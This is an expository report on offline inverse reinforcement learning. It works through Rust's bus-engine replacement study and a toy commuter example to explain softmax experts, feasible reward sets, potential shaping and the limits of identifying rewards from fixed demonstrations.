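# Inferring reward functions from fixed expert demonstrations: what can be identified and why offline inverse reinforcement learning is hard

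## What offline inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve by assigning a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst has a fixed record of an expert's decisions and cannot collect more.

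The problem arises when people make good decisions but cannot write down their objective. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives two examples: a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert helicopter pilots.

Economists and computer scientists came to this problem separately. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice, which estimates preferences from sequences of choices. In one of its founding works, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), Rust inferred the objective from observed maintenance decisions, and in a footnote he called this the "inverse" problem. Operations researchers usually work in the other direction, assuming an objective and deriving the best maintenance strategy from it. In machine learning, Stuart Russell posed the problem in an abstract, *Learning Agents for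 Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, intended for teaching machines skills by example and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that they have converged on similar mathematics.

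### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust's expert was Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he either kept each bus's engine going with normal maintenance or replaced it with a new or rebuilt one. Waiting too long risked a breakdown on the road, and replacing too early wasted a working engine. Rust obtained the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after five years and more than 200,000 miles.

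Both fields describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice with five parts. The state s is the information relevant to the decision, which Rust took to be the miles on the engine since the last replacement. The action a is to keep or replace the engine. The dynamics, or transition model, p(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state. Keeping the engine adds the month's driving to the mileage, while replacing it restarts the count from zero. The reward r(s,a) is how good the action is at that moment, apart from its later consequences. For Zurcher it is a negative cost. Keeping the engine costs a month's running expenses, including the expected cost of breakdowns and annoyed passengers, while replacing it costs the price of the job plus the running expenses of a fresh engine. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later month counts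 relative to the one before it.

A policy π(a|s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the expert can expect from there on. The action value Q(s,a) adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), its action value minus the value of the state. In the month Zurcher replaces an engine, the reward is very low, but Q may still be higher for replacement because the following months will be cheaper. Much of the difficulty arises because an expert's choices depend on Q, which combines present reward with expected future reward, while the analyst wants the present reward r alone.

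The demonstrations, or log, are the fixed record of states, actions and next states, which Kang writes as a list of triples (s, a, s′) from a single expert, without rewards. Rust likewise had no figures for operating costs or breakdowns, though he did have the average bill for a replacement, $9,499 for the newer buses and $7,513 for those bought in 1975. Although replacements cost about 25 per cent more on the newer buses, Zurcher made them 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust estimated that Zurcher acted as if monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by only $1.70 on the older ones, which would explain the earlier replacements. He inferred both numbers from the timing of the replacements.

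Symbols differ between the fields. Rust and Kang write β for the discount factor, while some machine-learning papers use β for how reliably the expert picks the best action. In this report, γ is the discount factor and α is the noise level in the expert's choices.

### Two models of the expert

Inferring rewards from choices requires an assumption about how the expert chooses. Ng and Russell assumed an exactly optimal expert, who always takes an action with the highest Q. The value of a state is then the largest Q available in it. Barring ties, such an expert takes the same action every time a given state comes up. Zurcher would therefore replace every engine as soon as it passed a single mileage threshold. But the engines he replaced had run anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, which no single threshold can explain.

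One could solve for the optimal rule and then add random error to it. Rust thought this inconsistent, because the expert would plan without accounting for their own random departures from the plan.

The usual alternative is the softmax expert, who takes better actions more often but not always:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

As α shrinks towards zero, the softmax expert turns into the exactly optimal one. As α grows, the choices approach a uniform lottery. The value of a state also changes, from the largest Q to a smoothed version of it:

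V(s) = α log Z(s)

This number is never below the largest Q and never exceeds it by more than α times the logarithm of the number of actions. Putting it into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[α log Z(s′) | s,a]

Q appears on both sides of the equation because Z is built from it, but Kang proves that the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at Q reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeating the step leads every starting guess to the same answer. The reward, dynamics, γ and α therefore determine the behaviour completely, but many rewards fit the same behaviour.

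Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the advantage, so choice frequencies measure advantages in units of α. In Rust's preferred model for the 1975 buses, the monthly chance of replacement levels off at about 7 per cent around 450,000 miles. The logarithm of 0.07/0.93 is about −2.6, so even at that mileage replacing the engine is worse than keeping it by about 2.6 α. Rust estimated the cost of a replacement at 10.1 in the same units. The actual bill was $7,513, so α is about $750 and the gap is roughly $1,900. Choices alone can't give these dollar values, because doubling every reward and α together leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

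### Why taste shocks and a bonus for randomness give the same formula

Economists and machine-learning researchers both arrived at the softmax expert, with different explanations of the randomness.

In the economists' account there is none on the expert's side. Zurcher knew things that the log does not contain: a component had failed, a driver had reported that the bus was running smoothly, the service bays were full. Rust represented such facts as a shock ε(a) added to the reward of each action, known to the expert and hidden from the analyst. The expert always takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a) and only looks random from outside. Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale α and mean zero. Leaving out a constant that centres the shocks, the chance that one option is worth less than x is

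P(Q(s,a) + ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s,a))/α))

The chance that all the options are worth less than x is the product of these terms. In a product the exponents add up:

P(best option ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/α) Z(s))

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by α log Z(s). With the centring constant restored, α log Z(s) equals the expected worth of the best option, which is the smoothed value in the soft Bellman equation. Each action contributes one term, exp(Q(s,a)/α), to the sum Z(s). Whatever the best option is worth, the probability that it belongs to a particular action is proportional to that action's term. The probability of choosing an action is therefore its term divided by Z(s), which is the softmax rule.

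In the machine-learning account there are no hidden facts. The expert picks a set of probabilities q(a) and receives, on top of the reward, a bonus of α times their entropy, H(q) = −Σₐ q(a) log q(a). Entropy is a measure of spread, largest when all actions are equally likely. In each state the expert maximises

Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) + α H(q)

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, makes Q(s,a) − α log q(a) equal for every action. Hence q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), which is the softmax rule again, and the shared value is α log Z(s). The quantity being maximised is the average of Q(s,a) − α log q(a) under q, so its maximum is also α log Z(s).

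Both accounts therefore lead to the same soft Bellman equation, Q and policy. Kang concludes that nobody can use a log of states, actions and next states to tell the two accounts apart.

The two versions still mean different things. In the economists' version, the average shock attached to an action, given that the expert chose it, is −α log π(a|s), and averaging over actions gives exactly the entropy bonus. The bonus is the payoff the expert gets from acting on private information. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason for people to care about entropy for its own sake; reinforcement learning researchers use it because it keeps a learning program trying new actions. The difference matters when a program replaces the expert. A program that replaced engines at random, at Zurcher's rate for each mileage, would replace the right share but often pick the wrong buses, because it would not know which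 ones had a failed component. If Zurcher had randomized because he liked variety, the program would do as well as he did.

The economists' derivation also assumes that, once the mileage is known, each month's shocks are unrelated to the previous month's. Rust tested this assumption and found strong evidence against it for the newer buses but not for the 1975 ones, possibly because the newer buses differed from one another in lasting ways.

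### Copying, predicting and learning values

An analyst who only wants to copy the expert needs the least of this machinery. Behavioural cloning copies the expert by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct label. With few states, the analyst can count how often the expert chose each action, for example the fraction of engines reaching a given mileage that Zurcher replaced that month. With many states, the analyst can train a neural network to give high probability to the recorded actions. Cloning doesn't require a reward, dynamics or a discount factor, and it doesn't assume that the expert chose well. This makes it the natural baseline for judging whether inferring a reward gains anything.

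Cloning works poorly where data are scarce. Rust's estimate of the replacement probability, based on a simple count of replacements, is erratic beyond 300,000 miles, where a single bus can move it to 0 or 1. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that cloning needs "unreasonably large and diverse volumes" of demonstrations to come near optimal performance. An inferred reward can help when data are scarce, even if it is the wrong reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, and their method aims to perform about as well as the expert without necessarily recovering the expert's weights.

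Predicting what the expert would do in changed circumstances requires more than a cloned policy. If the price of a bus engine doubles, a cloned policy gives the same replacement probabilities as before, because price was never one of its inputs. Adding price as an input would help only if it had varied in the past, and engine costs had hardly varied in Rust's data. With an estimated reward, Rust could change the price and solve the soft Bellman equation again to get the new policy.

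The answer then depends on the discount factor as well. Rust compared a far-sighted model of Zurcher (γ = 0.9999) with a short-sighted one (γ = 0). The two models predicted the same number of replacements at the actual parts price of $4,343, but the short-sighted model predicted more than the far-sighted one at lower prices and fewer at higher ones. Rust rejected the short-sighted model because it fitted the pooled data significantly worse. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found discrepancies in how the data had been processed, but they changed the estimates only modestly and barely affected the test results.

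Governments face the same kind of question at a larger scale. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied little over time, so past data offer little evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues that estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax left most Danes better off, raised revenue and reduced emissions.

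The most demanding purpose is to learn the expert's reward itself, perhaps to judge outcomes the expert never faced or to give the objective to a machine with different abilities. A reward should carry over to new settings where a policy would not, though lecture slides from McGill University (2024) reasonably list this as a presupposition. It holds only if the recovered reward is close to the expert's own, and success at a practical task is weak evidence of that. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. That is a good result for recommending routes on roads people already drive, but it does not establish how much travellers care about safety or scenery.

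### What "offline" takes away

Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the learner can act in the environment. In the standard loop that Jarboui and Perchet describe, the learner guesses a reward, finds a policy that does well under it, runs that policy, compares the resulting trajectories with the expert's, and revises the guess. Running the policy requires access to the environment, which a fixed log does not provide. A learner that overrates an untried action would normally try it and be corrected. Offline, the error remains and affects the estimated value of every state that leads there. The restriction is often unavoidable, since trying out half-trained policies on patients or in traffic is costly or unethical. Jarboui and Perchet ease the restriction by adding a second log of exploratory behaviour by non-experts, which many analysts will not have.

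The obvious substitute is a simulator. Rawat and Rust point out that most recent successes of reinforcement learning relied on one, using a model of the dynamics to generate thousands or millions of practice runs. The offline analyst can build a simulator only from the log, and can trust it only for the states and actions the log contains. Zurcher's case was easier because an engine's mileage grows predictably and replacement resets it. But if a doctor always prescribes a drug, the log has no record of what happens without it.

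An offline analyst also cannot question the expert, as Rust could. He tried several shapes for the way running costs rise with mileage. A cubic curve implied that replacements become sharply more frequent beyond 300,000 miles, while a quadratic implied that they become rarer after 350,000. Both fitted the records about equally well because few buses had gone that far. Rust ruled out the quadratic because he did not believe that an older engine would be less likely to need replacing. To choose among the rest, he showed Zurcher the candidate curves and asked which best described his practice. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at 7 or 8 per cent.

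## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

With unlimited demonstrations, an analyst could learn both the policy and the dynamics by counting, as long as every action keeps recurring in every state (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Even if the analyst also knew the discount factor γ, this information would not determine a unique reward.

A person is in one of two states, Home or Work, and has two actions, stay and go. Going always leads to the other state. Each step at Home brings a reward of 0 and each step at Work a reward of 1, whatever the action, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying at Work for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and going there from Home is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best policy is to go to Work and stay there. An analyst sees this policy but not the rewards.

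### Ng and Russell's inequality

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave the first description of all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They began with rewards R(s) that depend only on the state, and with an exactly optimal expert. Label the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1, and let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The value of following the expert's policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so

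V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix adds up the discounted number of future visits to each state.

Taking action a once and then returning to the expert's policy is worth R + γP_aV. If the expert is optimal, this can't exceed R + γP₁V in any state. Checking one departure at a time is enough. The total gain from switching to any other policy is a discounted sum of the advantages of the actions that policy takes, and if none of those advantages is positive, neither is the sum. R and γ drop out of the comparison, which leaves P₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

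(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

Each alternative action in each state gives one inequality. The inequalities are linear in R, and the analyst can compute every coefficient from the policy and the dynamics. For the commuter, V(Work) = 10 R(Work) and V(Home) = R(Home) + 9 R(Work). Both inequalities require V(Work) ≥ V(Home), which reduces to R(Work) ≥ R(Home).

The reward R = 0 always satisfies the optimality condition, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. So does any constant reward. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero solution degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal too. More observations can't rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an expert who is indifferent to everything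 may behave in any way, including the way the analyst observed. A method that always recognised indifferent experts would therefore misjudge some experts with real preferences.

Amin and Singh also separate harmless ambiguity from other kinds. Multiplying a reward by a positive number only changes its units, like counting in cents instead of dollars, and adding a constant to every state's reward raises the total by the same amount whatever the expert does. Neither changes the optimal policy in any environment with the same states, assuming, as here, that the process never stops. If the expert could end it early, the added constant would matter. Amin and Singh therefore treat (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same reward. By that standard, the commuter's reward is identified, at least among rewards that depend only on the state, because every reward with R(Work) above R(Home) rescales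 to R(Home) = 0 and R(Work) = 1. With three states, rescaling sets the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, but the inequalities usually confine the middle one only to a range.

Rewards that depend only on the state can also be too limited to explain what someone does. Suppose a person always goes from Home to Work and from Work to Home. Both choices are optimal only if V(Work) ≥ V(Home) and V(Home) ≥ V(Work), so only constant rewards fit. An analyst would have to conclude that the person doesn't care where they are, though they may enjoy the trip. Letting the reward depend on the action removes this restriction but allows many more rewards to explain the same behaviour.

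### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines it as all rewards r(s,a) that give no action a positive advantage over the expert's policy in any state. Actions the expert takes must have zero advantage, because their advantages average to zero and none is positive.

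Rearranging the definition of the advantage turns this condition into a recipe for writing down every feasible reward:

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s,a] − D(s,a)

D(s,a) is the amount by which an action falls short of the expert's choice. It is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. For any V and any such D, the formula gives a reward for which the expert is optimal. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the corresponding result for problems with a fixed number of steps.

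The commuter's true reward corresponds to V(Home) = 9, V(Work) = 10 and a shortfall of 0.9 for each of the two actions the person avoids. Raising the shortfall of staying at Home to 1,000 lowers the reward for staying from 0 to −999.1. The behaviour is the same, but the new reward implies that the person strongly dislikes an idle day at home. Setting both values to 10 and both shortfalls to 1 gives a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else. This reward only restates the policy, so optimising it reproduces the old actions in every environment, and inferring it gains nothing over behavioural cloning.

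For a fixed policy, advantages are linear in the reward, so sums and positive multiples of feasible rewards are also feasible. The feasible set is therefore a convex cone with its tip at the zero reward. This cone has full dimension. With n states, k actions and an expert who takes one action in each state, n state values and n(k − 1) shortfalls, one for each action the expert doesn't take, determine a feasible reward. That gives nk free numbers, as many as the reward has entries. If every shortfall is above zero, the expert's policy stays optimal after any small enough change to any entry of the reward.

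Even after normalisation, a reward that makes every policy optimal can remain feasible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same cone through occupancy measures, which record the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state and action. A reward is feasible if no achievable occupancy measure gives a higher return than the expert's. The paper fixes the scale by requiring the reward's entries to be non-negative and sum to one. This excludes the zero reward but allows a constant reward, with all nk entries equal to 1/(nk), which also makes every policy optimal.

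All of this assumes that the expert is exactly optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) also defines the feasible set for an expert whose distance from the optimum lies between two known bounds. If the lower bound is zero, this set contains every reward in the original cone, plus others.

### Potential shaping and the softmax expert

The first two terms of the recipe have a name of their own. Potential shaping takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

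r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s,a]

Suppose we change the reward at each step by adding Φ of the current state, where Φ is a function of the state, and subtracting the expected, discounted Φ of the next state. Over a whole path, each subtracted term cancels the next added term on average, so the changes add up to Φ of the starting state whatever the expert does. The idea comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper on adding rewards to guide a learning program without changing which behaviour is optimal.

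The softmax expert's choices are unaffected as well. Kang proves this by guessing the new action values and checking the guess. Let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r, and try Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it comes out of the sum in the smoothed value:

α log Σₐ exp((Q(s,a) + Φ(s))/α) = V(s) + Φ(s)

Put this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃:

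r̃(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) + γ E[V(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

The terms in Φ(s′) cancel, leaving Q̃, so Q̃ solves the equation. The equation has only one solution, so Q̃ gives the action values under r̃. In the choice rule, exp(Φ(s)/α) multiplies each action's term and the sum of those terms, so it cancels and every choice probability stays the same.

The converse also holds: two rewards that produce the same softmax policy, with the same dynamics, γ and α, must differ by potential shaping. Suppose r₁ and r₂ both produce π, with values V₁ and V₂. The logarithm of the choice rule gives, for each of them,

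α log π(a|s) = rᵢ(s,a) + γ E[Vᵢ(s′) | s,a] − Vᵢ(s)

The left-hand side is the same for both rewards, so subtracting one equation from the other gives r₁ − r₂ = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s,a], where Φ = V₁ − V₂.

Cao and colleagues put the two directions together in a single formula for every reward behind a softmax policy:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s,a]

Here v can be any function of the state, and it is the expert's value function under the resulting reward. Observing the policy therefore gives no direct information about how much better one state is for the expert than another. The reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The n undetermined numbers correspond to the values of v, one for each state.

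Economists had found earlier that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Rust had shown that dynamic discrete decision models are not identifiable in general, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what must be assumed to identify the rewards. They used a two-period model with a general distribution of taste shocks. Once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the current reward and future value of one reference action, only one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. If the analyst fixes these quantities differently, another set of rewards fits equally well.

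The discount factor is on their list because a short-sighted expert can behave exactly like a far-sighted one. Setting v to zero in the formula of Cao and colleagues gives r(s,a) = α log π(a|s), which does not contain γ. The expert's value is then zero in every state, so the future never affects a decision. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the point that for every dynamic model, some static model produces the same choices. Rust could reject the hypothesis that Zurcher was short-sighted only because he had restricted the shape of the cost curve. With an unrestricted reward for each mileage and action, γ = 0 would have fitted perfectly.

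### Why noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones

Now suppose the commuter is a softmax expert with α = 1 and the same true reward. Both places offer the same two destinations, so the smoothed values of Work and Home differ only by the difference in immediate reward, which is 1. At Home, going is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 more than staying, and at Work staying is worth 0.9 more than going. The commuter makes the better choice with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or 71 per cent, and the worse one with probability 29 per cent. An analyst can recover the difference in value from these probabilities, since log(0.71/0.29) is about 0.9.

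The exactly optimal commuter never picks the worse action, so the analyst learns that the action's shortfall is not negative but can't tell whether it is 0.9 or 1,000. A softmax expert would pick the worse action on about 29 per cent of visits if the shortfall were 0.9, and about once in 8,100 visits if it were 9. With an unlimited log, the analyst could easily tell these rates apart. The analyst can therefore infer the distances between actions from noisy choices, but only their order from perfect ones.

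This is why the two sets of candidate rewards differ so much in size. In the greedy case every entry of the reward can vary, so the commuter's feasible set has four dimensions. In the softmax case each shortfall becomes a known number, leaving only two free values, v(Home) and v(Work), but these can still give a misleading reward. With v = 0 at both places, the reward is −1.24 for staying at Home, −0.34 for going to Work, −0.34 for staying there and −1.24 for going Home. Under this reward neither place is better than the other, and the commuter likes setting out from Home but dislikes setting out from Work. It fits the data exactly as well as the true reward, under which the commuter cares only about being at Work.

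An exactly optimal expert can reveal more about the reward by taking several different actions in the same state. Each extra action must have a shortfall of zero, which turns one inequality into an equation. The demonstrations then show that these actions are equally good, but not how much worse any inferior action is.

The additional information in noisy choices comes partly from the log and partly from the softmax assumption that the expert makes worse mistakes less often, according to a known formula. If the person stays at Home 29 per cent of the time out of habit, the 0.9 measures the habit and not how much worse staying is. With an exactly optimal expert, the analyst can conclude less but needs no theory of mistakes.

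### Scale and other kinds of noise

As in Zurcher's case, choices determine the reward only relative to α, which measures how carelessly the expert chooses. The commuter who goes to Work 71 per cent of the time may have α = 1 and gain 1 from each step at Work, or may choose more carelessly, with α = 10, but gain 10.

The scale of the reward is harmless when an analyst wants the best policy for one expert, because multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes which action is best. Scale matters when the analyst adds the recovered rewards of two people or weighs one person's reward against a budget in dollars, because these calculations require common units. Analysts often fix the scale by setting α to 1, which assigns everyone the same noise level and therefore treats the more erratic person as caring less.

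The result that a softmax expert's behaviour leaves only one free number per state in the reward also depends on using entropy as the bonus for randomness. Entropy is only one way to measure how widely an expert spreads their choices. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) works out the feasible set for a general class of such terms, called regularisers. Its example has a single state and two actions, worth 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, the expert takes the better action 88 per cent of the time, and an analyst can recover the gap of 2 from the odds. With a different regulariser, a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, the expert takes the better action every time. The analyst can then lower the worse action's reward as far as they like without changing the behaviour.

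Under the squared penalty, if the better action is ahead by g, the expert takes it with probability (1 + g)/2 when g is below 1, and always when g is 1 or more. The analyst can therefore recover any gap below 1 exactly, as with the softmax expert. For example, a gap of 0.5 makes the expert take the better action 75 per cent of the time. Gaps of 1, 2 and 200 all produce the same behaviour, as they do with the greedy expert.

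Entropy avoids the problem because its slope becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero. Giving a neglected action a small enough probability always increases the entropy bonus by more than it reduces the expected reward, so the expert never abandons an action completely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any regulariser with this property leaves only potential shaping undetermined, provided the expert faces no other limits. The squared penalty and sparse Tsallis entropy, which some researchers choose because it lets the expert give poor actions zero probability, both lack this property.

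Rules that bind the expert have a similar effect. In another of their examples, the actions are again worth 0 and 2 and the expert receives the entropy bonus, but a safety rule forbids taking the better action more than 75 per cent of the time. The expert therefore takes it exactly 75 per cent of the time. An analyst who doesn't know about the rule infers from these three-to-one odds that the gap in reward is log 3, about 1.1, when it is actually 2. An analyst who knows the rule can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.1.

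### When the difference between rewards begins to matter

Return to the exactly optimal commuter and shape the true reward with Φ(Home) = 0 and Φ(Work) = 10.

| State and action | True reward | Φ(s) − 0.9 × Φ(next state) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Home, go | 0 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −9 |
| Work, stay | 1 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 2 |
| Work, go | 1 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 11 |

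The best policy is the same under the shaped reward, although the new numbers seem to describe someone who finds the trip to Work painful and is very glad to leave. Staying at Work for ever is now worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and going there from Home is worth −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9. Staying at Home for one step before going is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so going at once is better. Going Home from Work and then returning is worth 11 + 0.9 × 9 = 19.1, so staying is better. Each alternative is worse by 0.9, as it was under the true reward. An analyst who wants to copy the commuter in this environment can use either reward.

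Now suppose the trains become unreliable, and "go" from Home succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. After a failure the person is still at Home and can try again. Under the true reward, the value x of trying until it works satisfies

x = 0 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6x)

which gives x = 3.6/0.46, about 7.8. Staying at Home for ever is worth 0, so the person should still go. Under the shaped reward the same policy satisfies

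x = −9 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 20 + 0.6x)

and x = −1.8/0.46, about −3.9. Staying at Home is worth 0, so the best policy is never to leave. A planner that used the shaped reward would keep the person at Home for ever, and by the person's own standard would throw away 7.8.

The error comes from the −9 for going, which was the right offset when every trip reached Work, where Φ is 10. With the unreliable trains, the expected offset should be 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6. Replacing −9 with −3.6 restores the value of 7.8 and the right decision. But the analyst has only a table of four numbers and cannot tell whether the −9 is an offset or a real dislike of travelling. Every trip succeeded in the original environment, so a penalty for setting out could not be distinguished from a penalty for arriving.

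This is consistent with *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which proves that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the dynamics, because the added reward in that paper depends on the transition from one state to the next. In the commuter example, shaping would subtract 9 on arrival at Work and nothing after a failed attempt, so the expected deduction would adjust automatically when the trains changed. Once the analyst averages over next states to get a reward r(s,a), its values depend on the old dynamics. The 1999 paper also proves that, apart from changes of scale, potential shaping is the only transformation guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when nothing more is known about the environment.

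The shaped reward leads to the right decision as long as the share of trips that succeed is above Φ(Work)/(Φ(Work) + 10). This threshold is 50 per cent when Φ(Work) = 10 and 91 per cent when Φ(Work) = 100, so in the second case a fall in reliability from 100 to 90 per cent is enough to keep the planner at Home. The log does not limit how large Φ(Work) can be, so for any drop in reliability, however small, some reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly leads to the wrong decision afterwards.

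Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general theorem of this kind for entropy and similar regularisers. The rewards that fit the expert in one environment all lead to the same behaviour in every environment with slightly different dynamics, under any safety limits, only if they all equal the expert's own reward up to a constant. A single environment never narrows the rewards this far when there are two or more states and the form of the reward is unrestricted. The theorem covers the whole set of fitting rewards, so a particular reward may still produce the right behaviour after a particular change. The commuter's first shaped reward, for example, would still do so if reliability fell to 60 per cent. But the analyst can't tell from the log which of the fitting rewards they have.

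Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged and which leave the result of each intended use unchanged. A source of data is good enough for a use if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. Any of the rewards described here can reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment, except constant rewards and others under which different policies tie with the expert's. Predicting behaviour after the environment changes allows much less ambiguity. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules shift when government policy changes the conditions they face. A forecast then needs the particular reward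 that drives the decisions, and finding it requires information beyond the log, such as data from a second environment or a known reward for one action.

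## Extra information that narrows the answer

The log of a softmax expert leaves one number undetermined in each state, the value v(s). An analyst can determine these values by assuming something about the reward or by observing the expert under different conditions. An assumption needs no new data, but a false one produces a wrong reward that still fits the log perfectly. Observations under different conditions are better evidence, but a fixed log may not include any.

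### Anchoring one action in each state

Economists usually pick an anchor action a₀ in each state and assume they know its reward. Doing nothing is often the natural choice, since a customer who buys nothing plausibly gets an immediate reward of zero. Once the analyst has fixed the anchors, the policy, dynamics and discount factor determine every other reward. Kang proves this in three steps, which also give a procedure for computing the rewards.

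The first step compares the actions within a state. Choice frequencies measure advantages, and subtracting one advantage from another removes V(s):

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = α log π(a|s) − α log π(a₀|s)

The second step finds the values. By the choice rule, the anchor's action value is V(s) + α log π(a₀|s). By definition, it is also r(s,a₀) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a₀]. Setting the two equal gives

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − α log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a₀]

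The analyst knows everything here except V. There is one linear equation per state, and because γ is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. The third step adds V to the differences from the first step to get Q, and then subtracts the future:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

For the softmax commuter with α = 1, the anchors can be staying at Home and going home from Work, with their correct rewards of 0 and 1. The commuter takes each of these actions 29 per cent of the time, and −log 0.29 is about 1.24. The equation for Home, V(Home) = 0 + 1.24 + 0.9 V(Home), gives V(Home) = 12.4. The equation for Work, V(Work) = 1 + 1.24 + 0.9 V(Home), then gives V(Work) = 13.4. With these values, the third step returns the correct rewards of 0 for going to Work and 1 for staying there.

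Suppose the analyst follows convention and also sets the reward for going home from Work to 0. V(Work) falls to 12.4, the same as V(Home), and the recovered reward changes.

| State and action | True reward | Reward with the wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Home, go | 0 | 0.9 |
| Work, stay | 1 | 0.9 |
| Work, go | 1 | 0 |

The wrong reward gives 0.9 for each attempt to leave Home. If someone locks the door, every attempt fails, so the real commuter gains nothing from either action and tries the door half the time. The analyst, using the wrong reward, predicts that the commuter will try it 71 per cent of the time, and a machine that maximised that reward would try the locked door forever.

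The two columns differ by potential shaping with Φ(Home) = 0 and Φ(Work) = −1, so no amount of data from the original environment can reveal the error. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because any softmax behaviour can be fitted by some reward with the chosen anchors. That is true in the original environment, but setting the anchor to zero in every state also means assuming that this action is equally good everywhere, which may be false.

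The anchor action must also appear in the logged data. Kang suggests using engine replacement as the anchor in Rust's problem, but Zurcher never replaced an engine at low mileage. A simple count therefore gives replacement a probability of zero at those mileages, and the logarithm of zero is not finite.

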